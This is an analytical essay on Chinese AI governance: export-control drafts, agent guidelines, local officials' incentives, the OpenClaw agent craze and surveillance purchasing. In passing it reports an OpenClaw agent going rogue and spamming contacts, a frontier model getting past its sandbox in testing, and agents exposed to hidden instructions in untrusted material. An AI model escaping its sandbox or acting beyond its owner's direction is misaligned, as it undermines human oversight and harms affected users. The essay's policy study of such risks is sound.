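In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies went further by issuing joint guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and the manipulation of algorithms. This comes close to making human control a duty, but Chinese guidelines of this type normally carry no penalties of their own, and a duty to "improve"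 an ability is hard to breach. Chinese standards also let developers choose whether to commission an outside safety assessment.

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and had binding ones in force by August. In contrast, guidance on human control was still under revision two years after the first framework described AI escaping it. The difference in speed may be partly technical, since there is no agreed test for whether an advanced agent will comply with a shutdown command. The CAC also already had officials whose job was to police speech. Slow progress on human control is therefore only weak evidence that the centre doesn't want it.

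### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) tied the goal of human control to export controls, a much more binding instrument. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement No. 48), issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export it bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI. Six of the AI entries would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

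The proposed bans include AI that generates and mutates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The technologies needing a licence include some chip designs, voiceprint recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

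The entry that matters most to model developers covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. Exporting it would require a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

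No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The two numbers differ so much because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token. A common estimate of training compute is

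C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, about 95 billion are active. If its developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here for illustration, the compute would be 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^25. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 5 × 10^26 and would be well over the limit. The parameter threshold therefore catches large Chinese models that the compute threshold would miss.

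The parameter threshold is also easier to avoid, because a developer chooses how many parameters a model has and could build one with 1.9 trillion and train it for longer. The top-ten condition makes avoidance less reliable. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety performance and training efficiency, among others, so a high safety ranking could bring a model under control. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A developer may not know whether it needs a licence until it sees where its rivals stand.

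A developer could also avoid needing a licence by publishing its weights before the catalogue becomes final, because the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk pointed out that this gives firms a reason to hurry. Careful testing takes time, so a rule justified on grounds of human control could, for some months, encourage developers to test less before release.

### What the exporter must do now

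Licences are still only proposed, but registration is already compulsory. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on MOFCOM's national platform, even if the export began before that date. This applies when a firm transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The exporter reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price.

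MOFCOM told reporters that exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, according to answers reprinted by ITHome. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk took as a possible reference to open-source releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministry's announcement named no penalty for failing to register. But registration gives the ministry a record of who sends what abroad, and ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system.

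Public comment closed on 15 November. The licence rules were not yet final on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them as a proposal. The final version may be less strict. MOFCOM took about a year to finish a draft catalogue it published in late 2022, and narrowed some of the new entries on advanced technology in response to industry comments, according to the law firm Han Kun.

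Provinces do most of the licensing under the existing procedure. An exporter of restricted technology applies to its province's commerce department, which reviews the deal with the province's science department. When ByteDance sought a licence during the dispute over TikTok in 2020, it applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau. If MOFCOM keeps this procedure for AI, Zhejiang would rule on exports by Alibaba and DeepSeek, both based in its capital, Hangzhou. That would add another layer of delegation, and a province has good reason to want its leading firms to sell abroad. The national register would at least let MOFCOM see some of what the provinces approve.

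### Which control the draft would give

MOFCOM's spokesman said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. He also spoke of AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. Xi had used both phrases in Shanghai in July. However, the danger the spokesman then described calls for access control: non-state actors or other malicious groups might obtain Chinese technology and attack sensitive systems with it.

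The draft's exemptions support the same conclusion. Without an export licence, a developer could train a model of any size, run it in China without testing the off switch, and sell foreigners access through an app or an online interface. Releasing open weights would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry described as approval more or less on filing, even though open weights are the one kind of export that nobody can take back. ChinaTalk classed the controls on frontier models as mainly a protection of intellectual property, and those on cyber tools and training data as mainly a matter of state security.

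Access control can still support human control. It can keep an attack tool away from people who would remove its safeguards, and a licence review gives officials a chance to ask for safety tests. But so far, none of the proposed conditions for large models requires them. The table compares the export rules with the earlier instruments.

| Instrument | Kind of control | Does it bind? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
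|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry (2022) | Mainly output | Yes | CAC and its local offices | Warning, suspended updates, fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Generative AI measures (2023) and test standard | Mainly output | Yes, for public services | Provincial CAC offices, then the CAC | No launch, or suspension |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | All four | No | No assigned inspector | None of its own |
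| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Mainly human | As guidance | Regulators, through other rules | Normally none of their own |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Access | Yes | MOFCOM | None named in the announcement |
| Draft export catalogue (October 2026) | Mainly access | Not yet | Provincial commerce departments, under existing procedure | Fines or prosecution, if adopted |

### Many ministries, no owner

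Each ministry wrote controls of a kind it already knew how to enforce. The CAC supervises online content and made control of outputs a condition of entering the market. MOFCOM supervises trade and proposed a licence for exports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry's growth and has its own AI standards committee. The police and the Ministry of State Security deal with cybercrime and espionage. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates AI Plus, so it is responsible for how fast AI spreads.

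The ministries' fields overlap, and a new rule can move a decision from one ministry to another. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, reviewed the deal, but a security review led by the planning commission reversed the deal. Under the draft catalogue, a similar sale could need an export licence, which would give the commerce authorities their own say. A ministry can thus gain power by writing rules about control. It gains less from human control of AI, which would need specialists it doesn't have and could leave it with the blame for an accident.

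The planning commission made its own claim in early November 2026, when it announced a plan for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment and for laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press reports. The reports described the plan as partly a response to the risk of AI escaping human control, but gave no text, timetable or way to measure compliance. A Foreign Ministry official had said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Such announcements deserve some caution, because a general AI law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without reaching the legislature. The commission would also be writing safety standards while pushing officials to adopt AI quickly, so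 it would be responsible for both tasks from the earlier model.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, looks like a candidate for testing human control of AI, since it presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Because it is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency, the government did not have to choose a winner among them. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions, while its priority at home was growth.

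The association's members include respected scientists who seem truly worried about catastrophic risks, and some member institutions evaluate models on their own. But a developer can launch a model without the association's approval. It was the British institute that found Kimi K3 getting past its sandbox.

### Whether guidance will harden into rules

Chinese guidance often becomes binding later, so its present status may understate the force it will eventually have. TC260 published a non-binding guide to labelling AI-generated content in August 2023. By September 2025, a mandatory national standard and CAC measures required such labels. The test for chatbots also began as a committee's technical document. OhmyNews described the same path for the third framework, from national standards to rules for each industry and then to procedures inside firms. China already has a guidance standard on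 the identity of AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026.

Labelling was an easy case, however, because an inspector can see whether a label is there and the CAC already policed the content being labelled. An identity standard for agents could become binding in the same way. It would help investigators trace an agent that misbehaved, but it would not make the agent stop.

A mandatory standard, or a new condition in the CAC's filing, would be better evidence for human control if it made developers show that an agent could be interrupted and contained. It would need a published test and testers whom the developer had not chosen. The first refusal would be stronger evidence than the standard. If the CAC held back a popular agent from a leading firm because it failed a shutdown test, other developers would learn that failing to ensure human control could keep their products off the market. The requirement would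 also have to apply to systems that government bodies run for themselves, which the generative AI measures do not cover.

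## Local officials who are promoted for meeting targets

City and district governments run many of the systems that the CAC's filing rules do not cover. They buy cameras and face-recognition software for their police, put chatbots in their service halls and have begun to use software agents for paperwork. Their leaders must follow any central rules on AI, but their careers depend on cadre evaluation, which gives them many other concerns.

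### From the national plan to the district scorecard

Cadre evaluation begins with the central government's goals in areas such as growth, jobs, pollution and public order. Each province turns these goals into targets for its cities, each city sets targets for its districts and counties, and they set targets for townships. Officials often set targets slightly higher than their own, so that one lagging district won't make the whole city miss its target. The Party committee at each level evaluates the leaders one level down. A district chief in Shenzhen therefore answers to the city's leaders, who answer to Guangdong's provincial leaders, who answer to the central leadership in Beijing.

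A local leader usually signs a letter of responsibility that lists his targets and the points each one carries. At the end of the year, his superiors add up the points and compare him with the leaders of neighbouring places, who are competing for the same few posts. Loyalty, age and powerful friends also matter, and political scientists disagree about how far economic results decide promotions, particularly near the top. But rivals can easily use a poor score against him.

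Under the "one-vote veto", a leader whose district has a large protest or a deadly industrial accident can lose his chance of promotion that year, however well the economy did. The veto comes closer than the rest of the system to rewarding controllability, because it makes officials care about rare disasters. However, superiors attach vetoes to events they can see. They will hear about a crowd outside the government building, but probably not about a software agent with too many permissions, unless it causes a leak or an accident that somebody reports.

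The Party also rotates its local leaders, partly to stop them building networks of their own. The formal term is five years, but many leave after about three. A leader who wants promotion therefore needs results that appear quickly.

Longgang, a manufacturing district of Shenzhen, shows how AI can become part of this promotion system. Since 2024 its government has used public building projects to give new technology its first customers. Xinhua reported that by October 2026 the scheme covered 381 projects worth 21.7 billion yuan, including a police network, and that 131 of them used AI. The district treats an official's record on innovation as important when deciding promotions. Its science bureau, together with the Party's discipline inspectors and the auditors, has also issued a list of failures that officials will not have to answer for.

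In terms of the two-task model, Longgang raised the reward for visible performance and lowered the penalty for some kinds of failure. That is a sensible way to get cautious officials to try new products. Xinhua did not say whether the list would excuse an official who let a system get out of control. The scheme's stated aims are lower costs, better quality, greater efficiency and demonstration projects that others can copy, but not keeping the systems under control. On 20 October the national planning commission named the scheme a model for the country.

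### Three years in office, twenty in power

Rotation also changes how much of a risk an official bears himself. If a serious failure has a yearly chance of p, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

Suppose a city's AI system has a 1% chance each year of failing badly. An official posted there for three years has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of being in office when it fails. A ruler who stays in power for twenty years has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰), which is about six times the official's.

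Suppose several months of testing would halve the yearly risk. The chance of a failure during the official's time in office would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and during the ruler's from 18% to 9.5%. If the official minds a failure about as much as a missed promotion, he will skip the testing whenever the delay would lower his chance of promotion by more than 1.5 percentage points. The ruler would accept a much longer delay.

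The comparison leaves out that an accident could end the official's career, whereas a ruler can survive the failure of one city's system and blame the mayor. The ruler also has hundreds of cities. If 300 of them each run a separate system with a 1% yearly risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 95%, so he should expect failures and may learn from them. He has more to fear from a fault that many cities share because they all installed the same model. No mayor has much reason to think about that danger, since his city would be only one of many affected.

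### Raising lobsters

In March 2026, local governments heard two messages within a few days about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had created the previous November. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, OpenClaw operates the computer itself. It uses whichever language model its owner connects to it to open files, run commands, answer email and book flights. Chinese users called running OpenClaw "raising a lobster", after its logo.

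OpenClaw needs wide access to its owner's data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads material from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. One user said the agent had "gone rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after gaining access to a messaging app, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. OpenClaw therefore raises problems of human control as well as access control.

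The first warning came in February, when the National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said that OpenClaw's default settings could expose users to cyberattacks and leaks, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese high-tech zone rolls out OpenClaw support policies*. But when China's legislature opened its annual session on 5 March, the government's work report mentioned AI agents for the first time and promised to foster new forms of the "smart economy", according to UDN's *龍蝦成大陸AI圈潮流！深圳龍崗支持OpenClaw發展 擬首發「AI龍蝦十條」* (2026).

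Longgang district published ten draft measures for OpenClaw on 7 March. The district would pay up to 40% of what a firm spent on buying or building agents, capped at 2 million yuan a year, and up to 1 million yuan for showcase projects in fields including government services and medicine. Promising startups could get up to 10 million yuan in equity investment. The district also offered developers public data on transport, health care and city governance, with personal details removed.

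Wuxi's high-tech zone, near Shanghai, followed on 9 March with twelve draft measures. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*, which drew on the South China Morning Post, reports that at least seven local governments announced programmes within days. It gives these sums for six of them.

| Place | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen (Longgang) | Up to $1.4 million |
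| Hefei high-tech zone | Up to $1.4 million for housing, offices and computing power |
| Changshu | About $830,000 |
| Changzhou | About $700,000, plus $280,000 for computing power |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | About $700,000, plus computing resources |
| Nanjing | Free offices and computing resources |

Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, observed that the packages looked almost identical. Cheng noted that Beijing and Shanghai offered no special subsidies for OpenClaw in this round, and argued that the districts were competing over how many agents they could get running and how much computing power the agents used. Local governments used to compete over how many firms and workers they attracted.

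Futian, also in Shenzhen, went beyond subsidies and used the tool in its own administration. According to 杨 and 梁 (2026), in *OpenClaw︱「龙虾」掀AI代劳潮 深圳江苏银弹抢先机最高补贴百万*, the district put its first "government lobsters" to work analysing public opinion and guiding people through applications for official approval. Regulators had warned about the tool only about a month earlier.

By 11 March central authorities had told government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some notices banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the office network, while others only required prior approval. Some told offices to report existing copies for checking and possible removal. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and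 Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

The vulnerability database published fuller guidance for users on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, users were told to run the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep it off the open internet, avoid administrator accounts and leave the logs on. Most of this advice concerns access control, but tight permissions and complete logs also make it easier to limit an agent and find out what it did.

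Longgang held its OpenClaw conference three days later. Engineers from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, installed OpenClaw for free and gave out trial access to the company's own version, as Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reported.

### What Wuxi did about the risks

Wuxi's draft shows that some of the February warning had got through. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】無錫擬推12條措施支持OpenClaw部署及開發，最高補貼500萬元* (2026), the zone attached four conditions or promises to its money:

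- Anyone deploying OpenClaw must obtain a certificate that it works with domestic hardware and software.
- Cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw must give it only the permissions it needs and keep it out of directories of sensitive data.
- The platforms must hold regular exercises in attack and defence.
- The zone would look into opening a compliance centre to advise firms on sending data abroad and on intellectual property.

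The certificate serves supply control, and most of the other clauses serve access control. Limiting permissions also helps human control, because an agent without access to a payment system can't empty an account by mistake. But the reported clauses don't require anyone to show that an agent stops when told to or that its owner can undo what it has done, and an official can check a certificate more easily than a shutdown test.

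Chinese firms responded to the central government's concerns in a similar way, by selling versions of OpenClaw that ran on Chinese AI models and processed data on domestic servers or the user's own machine. Nikkei Asia thought this should address many of Beijing's concerns about data security. It does little to keep the agent under human control, because an agent running on a Chinese model can still delete the wrong files.

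### Growth and caution as two orders

The districts' subsidies did not strictly conflict with Beijing's warnings. The central government's notices covered computers in state offices, whereas the subsidies went mainly to private firms. The vulnerability database explained how to use OpenClaw more safely and did not forbid the public to use it. Longgang and Wuxi both presented their drafts as part of the national AI Plus programme, according to CNA's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*.

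State bodies above the district level were also encouraging OpenClaw. The National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks, according to *China's OpenClaw boom* by the research firm China Policy. The firm found no unified central policy and thought the authorities were quietly letting local governments experiment.

On this reading, Beijing wanted both growth and caution, and local officials worked harder on growth because it would show up in their results. The two-task model predicts this even if no official disobeys. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that her province had little foundation for an AI industry, but her city had still set up an AI task force with nine working groups. "You have to talk about AI all the time," she said, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind." She did not mention a similar fear of appearing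 careless.

Another possibility is that Beijing may have cared about security in its own offices and been content to let everyone else take risks. In that case the districts did what the ruler wanted, and delegation didn't weaken the ruler's control. The subsidies to private firms fit either explanation. Futian's agents could be a better test, because they did government work, which was closer to what the centre was worried about. If Futian removed them or cut their permissions after the notices, the warning worked once it became an order to a specific kind of office. If the agents continued as before, that would be much stronger evidence than the subsidies that the centre's concern weakened as it passed down to local officials.

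Events later in the year suggest that both the centre's worry and local enthusiasm lasted. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on keeping agents under human direction, and in September the Minister of State Security included the lobster tool in his list of risks. Meanwhile, Longgang had launched seven AI products, including an agent that spots flooding and illegal street stalls and drafts a response for the city's managers. On 4 September it added an eighth, which gives each firm an AI assistant and up to a billion free tokens, according to the Guangdong newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The district advertised 100 billion tokens in all, enough to give 100 firms the full amount.

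Southern Metropolis Daily reported that on 28 September Guangdong's Party reform commission made supporting Longgang's AI and robotics test zone an important task for the whole province. Three weeks later, the planning commission praised Longgang's building projects. These responses gave Longgang's leaders no reason to regret moving fast, whatever they thought of the security warnings.

Other places found new numbers to raise. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August a district of Guangzhou offered up to 5 million yuan to support the "token economy", and localities from Beijing to Wuhan had similar schemes. Premier Li had boasted of China's daily token count in June, so officials knew that the figure mattered. But a token count rises even when an agent is spamming someone's contacts instead of doing its job.

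### DeepSeek the year before

The rush to OpenClaw resembled one in early 2025, when local governments hurried to install models from DeepSeek, then the most celebrated Chinese developer. They used the models to draft documents, analyse data, answer questions from the public and even draw up policies. The official who spoke to Nikkei Asia said that her government had pushed DeepSeek frantically. A year later, talk of DeepSeek had "quietly died down" and her colleagues mostly used Doubao, a ByteDance model that suited their work better.

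In October 2025 the CAC and the planning commission issued guidelines on government use of large models. They told county offices to generally reuse the models and computing power of higher levels of government, and warned against "digital formalism", or systems that exist mainly for show. The guidelines addressed a real problem with the evaluation system, since a county can report installing a model long before anyone knows whether it is useful. When OpenClaw arrived five months later, districts again hurried to associate themselves with it publicly, but most of their money went to firms, which the guidelines did not cover.

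Both rushes were compatible with supply control, because DeepSeek and Doubao are Chinese and Wuxi asked for domestic certificates. They provide less evidence about human control. Swapping one drafting tool for another does little harm if an official reads each draft before it goes out. An agent that can send the document itself leaves the official less time to catch a mistake.

### What police buy after a protest

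The best statistical evidence on local demand for regime AI concerns face recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads local police to buy more face-recognition technology, and whether the technology then helps them prevent unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from one of 7,837 face-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

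The researchers compared each prefecture (roughly a city and its surrounding counties) with itself over time, allowing for national trends and for local differences in income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary figures, that is about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back.

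Something else, such as an economic boom, might cause both unrest and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a natural experiment. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a particular city can affect whether people protest there, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. Unrest linked to the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. After buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

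The purchases seem to have limited unrest. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where police had already bought more AI. Having one standard deviation more AI cut this effect of the weather by about a quarter, and having a larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by other government bodies made no noticeable difference. The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the increase in purchases, because its simplest version falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

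These results suggest that one of the ruler's wishes, less unrest, reaches the bottom of the hierarchy. Superiors can count protests and block the promotion of leaders who have too many, and local police soon buy tools that reduce protests. However, the researchers did not show that career incentives caused the purchases. They checked whether weather affected unrest differently under leaders with good promotion prospects and found no clear pattern. This check measured how well ambitious leaders kept order, not whether they bought more AI.

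The contracts show demand for capability, but not whether anyone made the systems controllable. A contract counts the same in the data whether the police tested the software for months or never changed the default password. A fall in protests also doesn't show who could alter the watch list or whether an officer could overrule a false match. If anything, the timing is a little worrying, because a police chief who buys a system in the quarter after a protest probably wants it running before the next one.

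### The red codes in Henan

A system can also work as its operators intend and still be outside the ruler's control. During the pandemic, Chinese residents had a health code on their phones that was green, yellow or red. A red code could keep a person off trains, out of public buildings or at home.

In 2022 depositors at several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and some set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their Covid health codes turned red, although they had no sign of infection. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that local officials had reportedly changed the codes remotely to stop them travelling. After a public outcry, Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors announced that officials had improperly given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and they punished five officials.

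Cities and provinces had built the health codes with firms such as Alibaba, and the central government had backed them as a tool against disease. Officials in Henan used theirs to deal with angry savers. Human control in the narrow sense held, since the software did what people told it to do. The failure was closest to one of access control, but passwords would not have kept out officials who already worked with the system.

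The officials were also pursuing a goal that the centre shared, which was to prevent protests. A crowd of depositors in Zhengzhou would have counted against local leaders, and turning the depositors' health codes red was a quick way to keep them away. This goal gave officials a reason to misuse a system meant for controlling Covid. The result was worse for the centre than an ordinary protest, because people across China learned that an official could use their health code to confine them.

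Local officials may therefore have a strong interest in human control of AI, as long as they hold that control, because a city leader benefits from a system that does whatever his office tells it. Better engineering would have made the Henan system follow its operators even more reliably, but the ruler needed limits on what local operators could ask of it and a record of their changes that they could not erase. Local officials had little reason to ask for either, since both would have limited their own power.

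### When the order changes

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the health codes in a broader argument about surveillance. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Officials will harass many innocent people if they set it low and miss real opponents if they set it high. Better software eases this tradeoff but doesn't remove it, because real opponents are rare.

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and scans a city of a million people, of whom 100 are real threats. It will flag 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 people who have done nothing. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking the innocent people alone will take one officer most of a working year. Human review is one of the simplest forms of human control, but it directly slows the work that superiors reward the police for.

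Officials can also adjust the numbers they send upwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local authorities may suppress alerts or leave incidents out of their reports when leaders ask for stability, and may exaggerate threats to show their loyalty when leaders ask for vigilance. The centre then receives precise figures that partly reflect what it last asked for. Vendors may make this worse by overstating how reliable their systems are.

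The centre's demands also change suddenly. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a pattern in which the authorities tighten control at sensitive moments, then abruptly loosen it after a backlash and repair the damage with propaganda. Their main example is the end of "zero covid". Local officials enforced lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing dropped most restrictions. The police still detained or pressured some protesters.

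This example is limited as evidence about AI because a weakening virus and a struggling economy also pushed Beijing to change course, and a health code is much simpler than a model that predicts behaviour. In their essay, Anastasopoulos and Lian did not test how often such swings occur or whether they distort local data. But their account of gamed figures agrees with the pollution studies, in which officials cleaned the water that the monitors measured.

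Sudden policy changes should further weaken the interest in human control, because safeguards take longer to build than new policies take to announce. An official who spends a year training staff to question the system's alerts may find that his superiors now want more arrests. He can speed up the reviews without removing the reviewers by giving each of them so many alerts that they approve almost everything. Each alert's form will still carry a person's signature, so an inspector who checks only the forms will conclude that a human made every decision.

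## Security services that guard their own power and income

Police and intelligence officers can use a surveillance system in ways that inspection forms don't cover, such as selling its records or using what it finds to gain influence over the ruler they serve. The ruler still needs these officers for "preventive repression", the routine work of stopping opponents from organising before they become a threat. Much of that work is secret, so he sees little of what his officers do with their powers.

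### Politics and corruption

Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, built a formal model of this relationship. It has two players, a ruler and the security agents who prevent opposition on his behalf. The ruler wants to keep his "rents from power", meaning the wealth and privileges that come with ruling. The agents want to increase their own payoff, and they have two ways of doing so at his expense or behind his back:

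- Politics: the agents use their influence to take some of the ruler's rents, for example by demanding a say over appointments or a share of state contracts.
- Corruption: the agents enrich themselves in ways that leave the ruler's rents alone, for example by taking bribes from a businessman.

Dragu and Przeworski found that when security agents can only engage in politics, rather than choose between politics and corruption, both they and the ruler are better off, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power.

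The ruler might lose because officers collecting bribes are not watching his opponents. It is less obvious why having an extra option would hurt the agents, but a much simpler game with invented numbers shows one way this can happen.

The ruler moves first and gives the agents either wide or narrow powers. The agents then decide, out of his sight, whether to spend some of their time taking bribes. Finally, the regime survives or falls. Survival is worth 100, of which the agents take 30 through politics with wide powers or 10 with narrow ones. They get nothing from politics if the ruler falls. Bribes bring them another 15 with wide powers or 5 with narrow ones, and they keep this money even if he falls.

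| Powers | What the agents do | Chance the ruler survives | Ruler's expected payoff | Agents' expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Prevention only | 90% | 63 | 27 |
| Wide | Prevention and bribes | 50% | 35 | 30 |
| Narrow | Prevention only | 60% | 54 | 6 |
| Narrow | Prevention and bribes | 55% | 49.5 | 10.5 |

If bribery is impossible, the ruler grants wide powers and expects 63, while the agents expect 27. If bribery is possible, agents with wide powers will take bribes, because doing so gives them 30 instead of 27. The ruler foresees this and grants narrow powers, which leaves him with 49.5 and the agents with 10.5. The agents would gladly promise to refuse bribes in return for wide powers, but once they had those powers, they would have a reason to break the promise.

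The example assumes that the agents lose their political income when the ruler falls. Officers who expect to serve his successor on similar terms have less reason to protect the ruler, and a security chief who wants his job has no reason to.

Corruption also makes it harder to tell how strong a security service is. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) uses another formal model to show that a state can spend more on security and still be less able to repress when corruption and similar problems grow within its security services. A large surveillance budget is therefore poor evidence that the surveillance works, and even poorer evidence that anyone has made the systems controllable.

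### What the model suggests about surveillance AI

Neither model deals with AI, so each step in applying them to it is an inference. A surveillance system plausibly gives corrupt officers more to sell. They can look up far more people in a searchable database than in paper files, and selling a copy leaves no missing record for anyone to notice. If AI raises the income from corruption this way, the ruler has more reason to fear giving one agency wide powers.

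Access control will probably suffer most. An officer who sells database searches benefits from shared passwords and incomplete logs. He can delay an upgrade or borrow a colleague's account instead of arguing against better controls.

For an agency that seeks political influence, information is worth more if nobody else has it, so the agency has good reason to keep outsiders and rival agencies away from its system. It also has a reason to keep the ruler away from the raw data and to choose which alerts he sees. Access controls that work very well for the agency could therefore work poorly for the ruler.

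Human control is less directly at risk here, because corrupt officers and ambitious ones both want software that obeys them, whether or not that suits the ruler. The officials behind Henan's red health codes wanted the same.

### Loyal chiefs who cannot judge the system

A ruler who worries about this can appoint someone he trusts to run the agency. But *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024), a survey of research on autocracies, observes that dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

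*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), an earlier model by the same two economists, offers an explanation. A vizier who is good at weighing information can tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre vizier can't tell a serious plotter from a hopeless one, so he is safer staying loyal. Alexei Zakharov gave another reason in a 2016 paper on the same trade-off. An incompetent official has more to lose if the present ruler falls, because he is less likely than a capable one to have a good career under the next ruler.

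The same logic could apply to the head of a surveillance agency. A chief who understands machine learning can ask a vendor for test results and see why a successful shutdown drill proves little, but he could also hide an ally from the watch list without anyone noticing. A ruler who fears such deception may appoint someone without that knowledge, who will then have to take the vendor's word for much of what he approves.

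The two-task model illustrates how a less able chief can reduce effort on controllability. In the worked example, the superior rewarded controllability at 8 and his subordinate put in 4 units of effort. If a less able chief judges this work with twice the error variance, the best reward for controllability falls from 8 to 6, and effort falls from 4 to 1.33, which is 14% of what the ruler would have chosen himself.

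A loyal chief can still hire good engineers if he knows how to recognise them. The trade-off between loyalty and competence may also be milder in China than in a personal dictatorship. Egorov and Sonin argue that an institutionalised ruling party makes the loyalty problem less acute, and they include the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019 among the parties that managed succession by regularly rotating their top leaders. That protection may have weakened under Xi.

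### Why rulers create rival agencies

A ruler can have several agencies watch one another instead of relying on one trusted chief. The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that autocrats who mainly fear a coup tend to divide their security forces, while those who mainly fear a popular uprising tend to unify them. Divided forces find it harder to act together against the ruler, but they also share intelligence about the rest of the population less well.

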